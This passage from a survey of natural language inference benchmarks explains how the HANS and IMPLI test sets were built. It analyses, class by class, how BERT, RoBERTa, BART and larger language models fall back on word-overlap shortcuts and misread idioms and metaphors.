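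| Lexical overlap heuristic | Entailment if all words match | 100 / 0 | – |
| Subsequence heuristic | Entailment if the hypothesis is an unbroken run | 100 / 0 on such pairs | – |
| Constituent heuristic | Entailment if the hypothesis is a grammatical unit | 100 / 0 on such pairs | – |
| Low-overlap bias | Non-entailment if few words match | – | 0 / 100 |
| Word frequency | Entailment if the hypothesis has the more common verb, otherwise non-entailment | Usually –, because the sentences share the verb | 100 / 0 if its verb is more common, 0 / 100 if rarer |
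| Prior belief | Entailment if the model treats the hypothesis as true, otherwise non-entailment | 100 / 0 if treated as true, 0 / 100 if not | 100 / 0 if treated as true, 0 / 100 if not |
| Several cues for entailment | Entailment | Near 100 / near 0 | Less extreme, because low overlap favours the other answer |

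## HANS: a test set on which word-matching rules must fail

Only 261 of MNLI's training pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, so McCoy and colleagues generated a test set in which half the pairs do. They published it in 2019 as HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). In each of its 30,000 pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a model that follows the heuristic will always answer "entailment" and be wrong on 15,000 pairs.

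### Building the items from templates

For each of the three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates whose hypothesis follows from the premise and five whose hypothesis does not. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. The two classes are the same size, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%, and overall accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

A template is a sentence pattern with open slots. In "The N1 P the N2 V", N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling the slots with "bankers", "near", "judge" and "danced" gives the premise "The bankers near the judge danced". The hypothesis pattern, "The N2 V", then gives "The judge danced". Those three words appear consecutively in the premise, but it was the bankers who danced. The correct label is non-entailment whichever words fill the slots, so nobody has to label the pairs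 one at a time, as workers did for SNLI and MNLI.

The table shows one template of each kind, with an item built from it.

| Heuristic | Template | Item | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The N1 were V by the N2 → The N2 V the N1 | The doctors were thanked by the students → The students thanked the doctors | Entailment |
| Lexical overlap | The N1 were V by the N2 → The N1 V the N2 | The doctors were thanked by the students → The doctors thanked the students | Non-entailment |
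| Subsequence | The N1 V the N2 P the N3 → The N1 V the N2 | The bankers saw the judge near the artist → The bankers saw the judge | Entailment |
| Subsequence | The N1 P the N2 V → The N2 V | The bankers near the judge danced → The judge danced | Non-entailment |
| Constituent | P the N1 V1, the N2 V2 the N3 → The N1 V1 | Because the actors slept, the lawyer called the manager → The actors slept | Entailment |
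| Constituent | P the N1 V1, the N2 V2 the N3 → The N1 V1 | Unless the actors slept, the lawyer called the manager → The actors slept | Non-entailment |

The two passive items have the same premise, and the two constituent items differ only in "because" and "unless". In all four items, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a word-matching rule cannot distinguish the items in either pair.

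### What the controls rule out

A model could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise, because books do not read. Such items would raise non-entailment accuracy just as the hypothesis-only cues in SNLI do. McCoy and colleagues avoided them by taking their core vocabulary from an earlier study by Ettinger and colleagues. Any noun in that vocabulary makes sense as the subject of any verb or the object of any transitive verb. Some templates needed more words, which McCoy and colleagues checked by hand.

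Another control guards against low scores caused by unfamiliar uses of a verb. The premise "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but recognizing this requires knowing that "believed" can take a whole clause. A model trained only on phrases like "I believed the man" would fail because it had not learned this use. So McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each construction the item depends on. This does not ensure that whole sentence patterns are common, and some are probably rare in MNLI, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", where the senators received the payment.

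HANS also excludes items that fit a narrower heuristic than the one they are meant to test. In the lexical overlap items, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in the subsequence items it is never a complete grammatical unit. An error on a non-entailed lexical overlap item therefore cannot come from the subsequence or constituent heuristic. But because the three conditions are nested, an error on a constituent item may come from any of the three heuristics.

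A pilot study had shown that networks can use words like "no" and "not" as a shortcut to the right answer, and the HANS templates have no slot for such words. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018) tested five neural networks on 88 non-entailed pairs, such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story". The networks were right on 3% to 24% of the pairs, and most of the pairs they got right happened to have a word like "no" or "not" in the premise. Deleting these words leaves the correct label unchanged, but accuracy dropped to between 0% and 3%.

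### The four models of 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS without further training. Three of them represent sentences in different ways, each of which might encourage a different heuristic. DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words between the two sentences regardless of their order. ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) processes the words in sequence. SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) combines words into phrases using a grammatical analysis supplied with the sentence. The fourth was BERT, then among the best models on MNLI.

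The table gives accuracies in percent. On HANS, an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. The three figures in the HANS class columns are for the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent items, in that order.

| Model | MNLI, three labels | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 50 |
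| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 | 55 |

Nine of the twelve non-entailment figures are below 10%. A program that picked one of the three labels at random would score about 67% on these items, much better than the models, although its overall score would be about the same as theirs.

BERT was the only one of the four models with a clear ability to separate the classes. The signal detection formulas give it a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8, while d′ for the other three is close to 0. BERT's criterion (c) is about −1.6, a strong bias toward "entailment". With the same sensitivity and no bias, it would score about 65% on each class. These figures are rough because they pool very different kinds of sentence, but they suggest that BERT's 12% average on the non-entailed items understates its ability to distinguish them from entailed ones.

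A model's structure was a poor guide to which heuristic it followed. SPINN, whose input includes the grammatical units, did better than DA and ESIM on the non-entailed constituent items, although one might have expected it to favour the constituent heuristic. McCoy and colleagues took this as a sign that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that a model with the right structure can use it.

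### BERT's uneven results

BERT's non-entailment accuracy ranged from 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", to about 50% on its best template. It was 10% or lower on ten of the fifteen non-entailed templates. Several of these templates have a close counterpart among the entailed ones, and comparing the two gives a fairer reading of the scores. The last column below gives Youden's J in percentage points, which is the percentage of entailed items that BERT accepted minus the percentage of non-entailed items that it accepted.

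| Construction | Accuracy, entailed version | Accuracy, non-entailed version | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sentence, with the roles kept or reversed | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" (lexical overlap items) | 77% | 39% | 16 |
| Clause after "because", or after "if" or "unless" | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Main clause beside "although", or beside "if" or "unless" | 100% | 0% | 0 |
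| Clause after "remembered that", or after "said that" | 99% | 22% | 21 |
| Clause joined by "and", or by "or" | 100% | 1% | 1 |
| Sentence with "certainly", or with "probably" | 100% | 8% | 8 |

BERT accepted every valid inference from a passive sentence to an active one, but it also accepted every inference that reversed who did what, so its perfect score on the valid inferences doesn't show that it understood the passive.

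The 39% on conjunctions is weaker evidence of comprehension than it appears. A typical item pairs the premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists". BERT also rejected 23% of the valid inferences from such sentences, so more than half of its correct rejections may reflect a general tendency to answer "non-entailment" for sentences of this form.

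The result for "if" and "unless" is better evidence of discrimination, because BERT accepted all of the matching items with "because". It seems to have learned that a clause directly after "if" or "unless" may not be true, but it had not learned how these words affect the rest of the sentence. From sentences like "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned", it always inferred that the second clause was true. A rule tied to the position of one word would produce this combination of results, but a general understanding of conditionals would not.

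McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may adopt a broad heuristic and make exceptions for special cases, or that some templates are easier than others. Some correct rejections may also come from a poorer grasp of grammar. According to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), models that resist the constituent heuristic tend to do worse on MNLI and on most other diagnostic sets, perhaps because they have failed to learn the syntax that the heuristic depends on. But models that rejected more of the non-entailed lexical overlap items tended to do better on MNLI. BERT's perfect score on the "because" items counts against poor grammar as the explanation in its case.

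BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, even though it scored zero on subject-object swaps. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Goldberg in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires the distinction. They conclude that BERT probably had the information, but that training on MNLI did little to teach it to use that information for inference.

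Any single figure here is weak evidence. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66% across training runs. The number of templates also limits general claims about how BERT treats matching words, which rest more on the fifteen non-entailed constructions than on the 15,000 pairs. If the fifteen were a random sample of possible constructions, which they are not, the 95% interval around BERT's 12% accuracy would run from about 3% to 21%.

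### How people did

To check that HANS is not too hard for people, McCoy and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge part of it. They took 20 items from each of 114 categories, defined by template version and key word. Each worker judged 57 of these items and ten control items. In five of the controls the two sentences were identical, and in the other five the hypothesis was the premise with "did not" added. McCoy and colleagues excluded anyone who got any control wrong, which removed 105 of the 200 workers.

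The remaining 95 workers were right 76% of the time. Three linguists who had not heard of HANS scored 97% on a smaller set with one item per category, which shows that the labels are sound and that a careful reader can work them out. The workers scored below the 92% that people from the same pool had reached on MNLI in another study, so HANS is harder than MNLI for ordinary readers.

How the workers' errors divided between the classes matters more for the argument. They were right on 75% of the entailed items and 77% of the non-entailed ones. If the same 76% average had come from 97% on entailed items and 55% on non-entailed ones, people would have leaned the same way as the models, and the cause might have been something in the sentences themselves, such as an ambiguity that makes the hypothesis seem acceptable. Difficulty alone should lower accuracy on both classes, whereas a word-matching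 rule raises it on entailed items and lowers it on non-entailed ones, as happened with the models. BERT beat the workers by about 22 points on the entailed items and trailed them by about 65 on the non-entailed ones.

The controls removed more than half of the workers. They would certainly have removed anyone who always gave the same answer, but not a worker who used the lexical overlap heuristic. Such a worker would accept the identical sentences, reject the negated ones because "did not" is missing from the premise, and pass all ten controls. If many people had used the heuristic, the imbalance would still have appeared among the 95 who remained. The exclusions do limit the result to attentive readers, since the discarded workers spent less than half as long on each item (4.2 seconds against 8.9).

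The balance is also an average, so it may hide any shortcuts people use on particular constructions. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment by Christianson and colleagues in which participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some later answered yes when asked whether Jerry had played the violin. HANS has a template of this type.

### From the scores to the heuristic

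The argument that these models use word-matching heuristics has four premises:

1. The HANS labels are correct, and a competent reader can work them out.
2. A model that follows the heuristics will score near 100% on the entailed items and near 0% on the non-entailed ones.
3. The four models scored close to this.
4. Nothing else is likely to have caused such scores.

The linguists' 97% supports the claim about the labels. The prediction for a heuristic-following model holds by construction, at least for the lexical overlap heuristic, which covers all 30,000 items. The scores of DA and ESIM fit that prediction almost perfectly. BERT's scores fit it less closely, and because BERT got 50% on clauses after "if" and "unless", no single rule of this kind can describe all of its answers.

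The data give least support to the claim that word overlap alone caused the scores. They do count against several other explanations. The models had no general habit of answering "entailment", because BERT's 84% on MNLI guarantees that it correctly rejected roughly three quarters of the non-entailed pairs there. The verb control makes ignorance of the verbs unlikely, and the balance in the human errors makes difficulty an inadequate explanation. But every pair in HANS has complete overlap, so no comparison within HANS can show that overlap produces the answer "entailment". In every pair, the two sentences are also short, artificial and similar in topic, and the hypothesis is never longer than the premise. A model that answered "entailment" for any of these reasons would get the same scores. DA is a special case because it cannot register word order, so it has to treat a sentence and its subject-object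 swap alike.

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) raised a related objection in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They argued that an imbalance across thousands of items shows how a model behaves in general, but not how far it used the heuristic on any one item. They estimated how much each training pair had contributed to BERT's answer on 30 HANS items, one from each template. The most influential training pairs, whether they pushed toward the answer or away from it, tended to have high overlap. This tendency was about five times as strong as for ordinary MNLI pairs. But it was equally strong when BERT answered "non-entailment", so drawing on high-overlap pairs did not determine which answer BERT gave. A model that had learned valid rules might also draw on the training pairs that most resemble the test item. Han and colleagues call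 this kind of evidence necessary but not sufficient.

Editing the sentences is a more direct test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to rewrite MNLI pairs so that a suspected cue disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. In a manual check of 100 rewritten pairs, 94 had kept their label. Removing high overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by an average of 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on which of three definitions of overlap was used, and the effect was reliable in both BERT and RoBERTa. These figures are upper limits for each cue, because rewriting a sentence always changes more than one thing and the edits often removed several cues together.

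The same experiment gives some idea of how often an inference like the one from HANS goes wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava began with ten cues and checked whether each model gave the associated label too often when the cue was present but the label was wrong. Both models did so for all ten cues. But when the cues were removed, only nine proved to affect BERT's answers and only six RoBERTa's. The overlap cues affected both models. Rajaee and colleagues also found that BERT's bias toward "entailment" on SNLI grows with overlap. Together, these results make the conclusion about BERT fairly secure, though the evidence comes from outside HANS. McCoy and colleagues were mostly careful on this point and described the models' behaviour as consistent with the heuristics.

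BERT still behaves this way when retrained. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports ten new runs in which BERT labelled 94.7% of HANS items as entailment and scored 52% overall, which implies a non-entailment accuracy of about 7%.

Larger models show a weaker form of the pattern. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored above 99% on the entailed HANS items, but they scored 39% and 45% respectively on the non-entailed ones. The non-entailed scores are below chance, but too high for a model that only follows the lexical overlap heuristic. Qwen's figures give a d′ of about 2.3, nearly three times BERT's in 2019, and a c of about −1.3, a strong bias toward "entailment". Without that bias, a model with the same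 sensitivity would score about 87% on each class. Llama's sensitivity appears to be at least as high, but its entailment accuracy of 99.9% is too close to 100% for a reliable estimate. The low non-entailment scores of these two models reflect their bias toward "entailment" much more than an inability to tell the two classes apart.

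## IMPLI: idioms and metaphors that keep the words and change the meaning

HANS pairs keep a sentence's vocabulary and change its grammar. IMPLI (Idiomatic and Metaphoric Paired Language Inference) contains pairs of similar sentences whose relation depends on an idiom or a metaphor. An *idiom* is a phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words, such as "kick the bucket" for "die". A *metaphor* describes one thing in terms of another, as in "the gun kicked into my shoulder".

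*IMPLI* (Stowe, Utama and Gurevych, 2022) combines 24,029 sentence pairs assembled by a program with 1,831 written by hand. On the assembled pairs, the larger of the two models tested classified 87% of the correct idiom paraphrases as entailed, but also 58% of the false ones.

### Building the pairs

For the idioms, Stowe and colleagues used three collections of English sentences whose compilers had marked each idiom as figurative or literal. They took definitions from online dictionaries, and two graduate students in linguistics corrected them until each was accurate and fitted into a sentence as the idiom did. A program then replaced the idioms with the resulting 697 definitions.

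When an idiom is replaced with its figurative meaning, the new sentence follows from the original if the idiom was used figuratively, but not if the same words were used literally. For example, "I must have a word with them" entails "I must speak privately with them". "In the docks" can mean "under scrutiny", but not in a sentence about a marina, so there the new sentence does not follow.

The students also invented false definitions that would seem plausible to someone who had never heard the idiom, such as "tailor" for "man of the cloth" and "bathe" for "come clean". The program replaced the idioms in figurative sentences with these definitions, which produced most of the non-entailed pairs.

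For the hand-written pairs, the students first rewrote figurative sentences in literal language. They then wrote hypotheses that do not follow, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. They made another set by replacing key words in the literal versions of idioms with opposites. The table shows one example of each kind of non-entailed pair.

| Kind | Premise | Hypothesis | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
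| Idiom, definition in a literal context | There's a marina down in the docks | There's a marina down under scrutiny | 886 |
| Idiom, false definition | After taking a bow, the cast met Margaret backstage | After apologizing, the cast met Margaret backstage | 6,116 |
| Idiom, antonym | Alison makes the grade for Scotland | Alison fails for Scotland | 375 |
| Idiom, hand-written rewrite | Now Paul will think twice | Now Paul will score twice | 254 |
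| Metaphor, hand-written rewrite | The gun kicked back into my shoulder | The mule kicked back into my shoulder | 282 |

The entailed pairs consist of 16,652 assembled and 532 hand-written pairs with idioms, and 375 assembled and 388 hand-written pairs with metaphors.

A model must have learned what an idiom means to reject a false definition of it. Rejecting a correct definition in a literal context depends instead on detecting that the words are not an idiom there, and having learned the idiom's usual meaning may even mislead the model.

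### Results for each kind of pair

Stowe and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on MNLI and averaged five training runs for each. They merged the neutral and contradiction labels before training, so random guessing scores 50% on each class. The larger model, roberta-large, scored 89.9% on MNLI. On IMPLI's idiom entailments, it scored 86.6% on the assembled pairs and 88.9% on the hand-written ones. On the metaphor entailments, it scored 93.6% on the assembled pairs and 87.1% on the hand-written ones.

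The table below gives its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs. The third column gives Youden's J in percentage points, and the last gives d′. Both combine the row's accuracy with the accuracy on entailed pairs that have the same figure of speech and origin (assembled or hand-written).

| Kind of non-entailed pair | Accuracy | Difference in acceptance (points) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom, definition in a literal context | 53.6% | 40 | 1.2 |
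| Idiom, false definition | 41.8% | 28 | 0.9 |
| Idiom, antonym | 77.7% | 67 | 2.0 |
| Idiom, hand-written rewrite | 34.8% | 24 | 0.8 |
| Metaphor, hand-written rewrite | 84.0% | 71 | 2.1 |

Roberta-large scored below 50% on false definitions and on hand-written idiom rewrites. A bias toward answering "entailment" explains only part of this. With the same sensitivity and no bias, it would score about 67% on pairs with false definitions and 66% on hand-written ones, still far below its 90% on MNLI. Bias accounted for most of the low scores of Llama and Qwen on HANS, but roberta-large is also poor at telling right from wrong paraphrases of idioms. Model size made little difference, as the smaller model's accuracy was within four points of roberta-large's on every kind of non-entailed pair.

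Wrong labels cannot account for much of the low accuracy. The students checked a sample of 100 assembled non-entailments and found the intended label right for 90%. Even if the model was marked wrong on every mislabelled pair, removing those pairs would raise its accuracy on the assembled non-entailments only from 43% to 48%. The hand-written rewrites are few, but the 95% interval around 34.8% runs only from about 29% to 41%.

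The result for literal contexts may have a different cause from the others. Stowe and colleagues suggest that a model memorises one figurative meaning for a fixed phrase and applies it even where the words are literal. They measured how often each idiom appears in an altered form, such as "the beans that were spilled by Martha" for "spill the beans". Accuracy on literal contexts was slightly higher for the more flexible idioms, which fits this explanation. But the correlation was only 0.19, and they had expected the opposite result, so the explanation still needs a separate test.

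### Why antonyms and metaphors are easier

Workers who write contradictions for NLI datasets often use antonyms, so a model trained on MNLI was trained on many examples of antonyms marking non-entailment. Some of IMPLI's antonym pairs also contain a contrast that can be recognized without knowing the idiom. In "I'll catch a cold" and "I'll become healthy", the word "cold" is enough to suggest illness. But recognizing "makes the grade" and "fails" as opposites requires knowing the idiom, so the 77.7% probably reflects both word knowledge and idiom knowledge.

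Stowe and colleagues point out that metaphors are common in everyday language, so the models' training data probably included the same or similar ones. Many metaphors are also established senses of a single word. A model trained on enough examples of "absorb the costs" can treat "absorb" as an ordinary verb with two meanings.

The way the students wrote the metaphor pairs may help too. In the pair that changes "gun" to "mule", a model could reject the hypothesis by comparing the two nouns, without understanding the metaphorical use of "kicked". Other pairs are better tests. To see that "You must adhere to the rules" does not entail "You must adhere the rules to the wall", a reader has to distinguish the two senses of "adhere".

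However, a visible change of word does not always lead a model to reject an entailment. "Think twice" and "score twice" differ in an ordinary word, yet roberta-large accepted about two thirds of the hand-written idiom rewrites as entailed. One possible reason is that the change often falls inside the idiom, where the model has learned to expect an unfamiliar phrase even in correct paraphrases, whereas paraphrases seldom replace "gun" with "mule".

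### How far word overlap explains the errors

Stowe and colleagues also examined overlap between premise and hypothesis using the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sentence into the other. For example, changing "gun" to "mule" takes three edits. They plotted the distances separately for the pairs the model got right and the pairs it got wrong.

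The distances between premise and hypothesis were much shorter in IMPLI than in MNLI, and shortest in IMPLI's non-entailed pairs. Many of the errors on non-entailed pairs occurred at these short distances. Stowe and colleagues concluded that the models treat word overlap as a sign of entailment, as McCoy and colleagues had found with HANS.

The conclusion is plausible, but overlap cannot be the whole explanation. IMPLI's hypotheses normally contain at least one new word, so the strict lexical overlap heuristic does not apply to them. A looser rule that labels any close match as entailment would fail on all five kinds of non-entailed pair. Yet accuracy ranged from 35% to 84% across the five kinds, and the students had tried to keep overlap high in both the kind with the lowest accuracy and the kind with the highest.

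Results on ordinary sentences also suggest another cause. In the SNLI experiment by Rajaee and colleagues, BERT correctly rejected 83% of the non-entailed pairs with at least 80% but less than 100% overlap. RoBERTa, a stronger model, rejected only 42% of the false definitions. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in other ways, but high, incomplete overlap does not usually cause so many errors.

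False definitions are also hard because they often match the literal words of the idiom. Someone who takes "come clean" literally might well accept "bathe". A model that relies on overlap would give the same wrong answer, but the literal reader could correct the error by learning the idiom. The scores on false definitions do not show whether roberta-large is relying on overlap or taking the idioms literally. Its 78% on antonyms suggests that it knows something about many idioms, though perhaps only whether they describe something good or bad.

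### An overall score of 73.8%

The assembled idiom pairs show how a majority class hides these errors. Of the 23,654 pairs, 16,652 are entailed and 7,002 are not, so always answering "entailment" scores 70.4%.

The accuracies for each kind of pair give roberta-large's overall score:

- It gets 86.6% of the 16,652 entailed pairs right, or about 14,421.
- It gets 53.6% of the 886 literal contexts right, or about 475.
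- It gets 41.8% of the 6,116 false definitions right, or about 2,556.

The total is 17,452 correct answers, or 73.8%. On the non-entailed class alone, the model gets 3,031 of 7,002 pairs right, or 43.3%.

So the model is only 3.4 points better than a program that does not read the sentences. It gets 3,031 more answers right on the non-entailed class but 2,231 fewer on the entailed class, a net gain of 800. A reader could not have inferred the model's 43.3% non-entailment accuracy from its overall score of 73.8%, because with this mix of classes that score guarantees a non-entailment accuracy of only about 11%.

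The classes are closer in size in the hand-written idiom pairs, with 532 entailed pairs and 629 others, but the non-entailed class mixes two types of pair on which the model performs very differently. It scores 78% on antonyms, which make up the larger share, and 35% on rewrites, for about 60% overall. A test with only one of these types would have made the model look either competent with idioms or much worse than chance.

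### A stronger model on the metaphor pairs

Larger models do much better on IMPLI's metaphors. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested seven prompted models on 668 of the hand-written metaphor pairs. Qwen2.5-72B scored 95.04% with a prompt that explained the task and gave two examples.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri doubt that this reflects an understanding of metaphor. They had another language model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language and kept the original labels. If the metaphors were the difficulty, Qwen's accuracy should have risen, but it fell to 87.57%. The rewriting also increased the average Levenshtein distance between premise and hypothesis from 12 to 35. They concluded that surface features such as overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphors do.

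Qwen's scores rule out the explanation that it answers "entailment" because the words match. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri report only overall accuracy on 668 pairs, without the class split, but it can be estimated from IMPLI's 670 hand-written metaphor pairs, of which 388 are entailed and 282 are not. The two missing pairs hardly affect the result. An accuracy of 95.04% leaves about 33 errors, so even if all of them were on non-entailed pairs, Qwen would get about 88% of that class right. A model that always answered "entailment" when overlap was high would get close to 0% on that class and about 58% overall. By the same calculation, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B each get at least about 86% of the non-entailed pairs right.

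Overlap could still help in a legitimate way, because when two sentences differ in one phrase, a model only has to judge that phrase, which makes both classes easier. A high score therefore shows less about how the model would handle ordinary text, though the model still has to judge the phrase correctly.

The evidence for even this weaker effect is mixed. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri used five datasets. Their builders had made four of them, including IMPLI, mainly by substituting words. Meta4XNLI consists of ordinary sentences from existing NLI test sets. Qwen2.5-72B's results were:

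| Dataset | Distance, original | Accuracy, original | Distance, rewritten | Accuracy, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6 | 95.4% | 24 | 88.6% |
| IMPLI | 12 | 95.0% | 35 | 87.6% |
| FLUTE | 24 | 87.5% | 37 | 86.7% |
| Fig-QA | 27 | 85.2% | 36 | 80.6% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101 | 90.5% | 108 | 88.6% |

In the first four rows, accuracy on the original pairs falls as distance grows. Meta4XNLI does not fit the trend, since Qwen did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA even though its sentences are the longest and its distances by far the greatest. On Fig-QA, which has unusual metaphors such as "the flightiness of a rock", the four smallest models improved by 1.5 to 7.3 points after the rewriting, although overlap had fallen, so the metaphors apparently made the task harder for those models.

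Individual errors are also evidence against a simple overlap rule. One IMPLI pair has the premise "And they felt it rising, rising" and the hypothesis "And they felt the carpet rising, rising". Qwen correctly rejected the hypothesis, but answered "entailment" after Command R+ rewrote the premise as "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height". The rewriting reduced the overlap, so a model that relied on overlap should have become less likely to answer "entailment". A published example from FLUTE shows the same pattern. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri list 77 IMPLI pairs that Qwen got right before the rewriting and wrong after it, and counting these by correct label would be a better test than a few examples.

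Some of the drop may not come from model errors, because the rewriting sometimes changed the correct label. In a Meta4XNLI pair, Command R+ replaced "muse" with "model" in the premise, so the hypothesis that the woman was Chanel's muse no longer followed. Qwen labelled the pair "non-entailment", which was right for the new pair but wrong by the old label. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri acknowledge this problem but do not count how often it happened. If Qwen were still 95% accurate against the correct labels, label changes in about one in twelve IMPLI pairs would explain the whole drop.

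These results don't prove that Qwen understands the metaphors, because other surface cues could produce high scores on both classes. In the entailed pairs, the students usually replaced the figurative word, so "absorbed the costs" became "paid for the costs". In the non-entailed pairs, they often kept that word and changed the noun it applied to, as in "absorbed the sunlight". A model could therefore score well by rejecting hypotheses that introduce an unrelated noun.

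A model could also reject hypotheses because they sound odd. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Meta4XNLI*, criticise IMPLI for including non-entailed hypotheses that give a figurative expression a literal but unnatural meaning. A hypothesis-only classifier could measure how well this oddness predicts the label, but neither their two papers nor the original IMPLI paper reports such a test for IMPLI.

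Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found that models did notably worse on the ordinary sentences of Meta4XNLI when the correct answer depended on a metaphor. In *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*, Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) also report that language models struggle with such inferences. Telling the models which two domains a metaphor connects (quantity and height in "rising crime") often improved their answers. This information should have made little difference if the models had already interpreted the metaphors correctly. IMPLI's metaphor scores therefore probably overstate how well models handle metaphors in ordinary text.

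### Teaching a model what idioms mean

If models fail on idioms because they have not learned what the idioms mean, training them on the meanings should help. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *IEKG*, tried this with 56,315 short facts about 1,229 idioms, such as what a person in the situation an idiom describes wants, feels or does next. They turned the facts into sentences with gaps and trained BART, a language model of the same generation as RoBERTa, to fill in the idiom's definition and the related fact.

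They then trained every version of the model on 13,650 of IMPLI's assembled idiom pairs, half of them entailed, and tested it on 1,157 hand-written ones. They also trained some versions on MNLI, before or after the idiom pairs. The table's column for all non-entailed pairs is calculated from the scores on rewrites and antonyms.

| Model and earlier training | Entailed | Rewrites | Antonyms | All non-entailed | Overall |
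|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, none | 95.8% | 52.8% | 14.7% | 30% | 60.1% |
| BART-large, MNLI | 96.2% | 35.0% | 81.3% | 63% | 78.0% |
| BART-large, MNLI then idiom facts | 96.0% | 68.1% | 77.1% | 73% | 83.8% |
| BART-large, idiom facts then MNLI | 97.5% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62% | 78.1% |
| BART-base, MNLI | 86.9% | 30.8% | 70.3% | 54% | 69.2% |
| BART-base, MNLI then idiom facts | 92.1% | 59.5% | 50.4% | 54% | 71.4% |

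Adding the idiom facts after MNLI nearly doubled BART-large's accuracy on the rewrites. Zeng and colleagues call non-entailment accuracy "a crucial barometer of true comprehension" and conclude that their model understands the sentences instead of relying on overlap. The unchanged score on entailed pairs gives them some support, because a model that had only become more reluctant to answer "entailment" would also have rejected more of the valid inferences.

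The other results make that conclusion less secure. The "non-entailment accuracy" that doubled excludes the antonyms, which are also non-entailed and on which the model got slightly worse. Across all non-entailed pairs, the gain is about 11 points, not 33. BART-base, the smaller model, got about 73 more rewrites right but 75 more antonyms wrong, so its improvement in overall accuracy came entirely from the entailed pairs.

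Training order also matters more than one would expect if the model had simply learned facts. When the model was trained on MNLI after the idiom facts, the gain on rewrites disappeared. The later training may have erased the knowledge or taught the model not to use it.

It is also unclear how much the facts themselves contributed. The best model scored 69.4% on rewrites of idioms in Zeng and colleagues' collection and 66.4% on rewrites of other idioms. They take this as a sign that the model generalises. But definitions cannot directly help with idioms that the model never saw defined, so most of the gain must have another source, such as a greater readiness to treat a phrase as an idiom.

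Each score comes from a single training run, and Zeng and colleagues did not tune the settings of the individual steps. The gain on rewrites was about 30 points in both sizes of BART, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences in the table are less reliable.

### Scores by class on newer tests

Most later work on figurative language uses FLUTE, a set of about 9,000 pairs with idioms, metaphors, similes and sarcasm. FLUTE has no neutral pairs, so every non-entailed pair is a contradiction. Gallipoli and Cagliero (2025), in *It is not a piece of cake for GPT*, reported accuracy on each class:

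| Model | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 examples in the prompt | 58.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o, 24 examples in the prompt | 93.8% | 95.4% |
| Gemma2 9B, fine-tuned on FLUTE | 96.8% | 95.2% |

GPT-4o and Gemma2 did well on both classes and showed little sign of bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo was strongly biased toward "contradiction", the opposite of what word overlap would predict. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%, but its accuracy on entailed pairs was not far above chance.

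RoBERTa scored 85.4% on FLUTE and 35% on IMPLI's hand-written idiom rewrites, but FLUTE's contradictions are more like IMPLI's antonyms. One FLUTE pair sets a promise that "was a poisonous snake" against one that "was a flower". A model can reject this pair using only the bad associations of snakes and the good associations of flowers. Gallipoli and Cagliero also ignored RoBERTa's "neutral" answers and made it choose between the other two labels, which removes a common source of error. High scores on FLUTE therefore do not establish that a model would reject false definitions or detect when an idiom is used literally.

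More recent models still often fail to switch to an idiom's literal meaning when the context calls for it, according to *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which tested interpretation without NLI pairs. Mixtral 8×7B did best on literal uses, with 67% in languages with plenty of training text, 81% in those with a medium amount and 60% in those with little. But it did worse on figurative uses in the medium and low groups, so part of its advantage may come from a general preference for literal readings.

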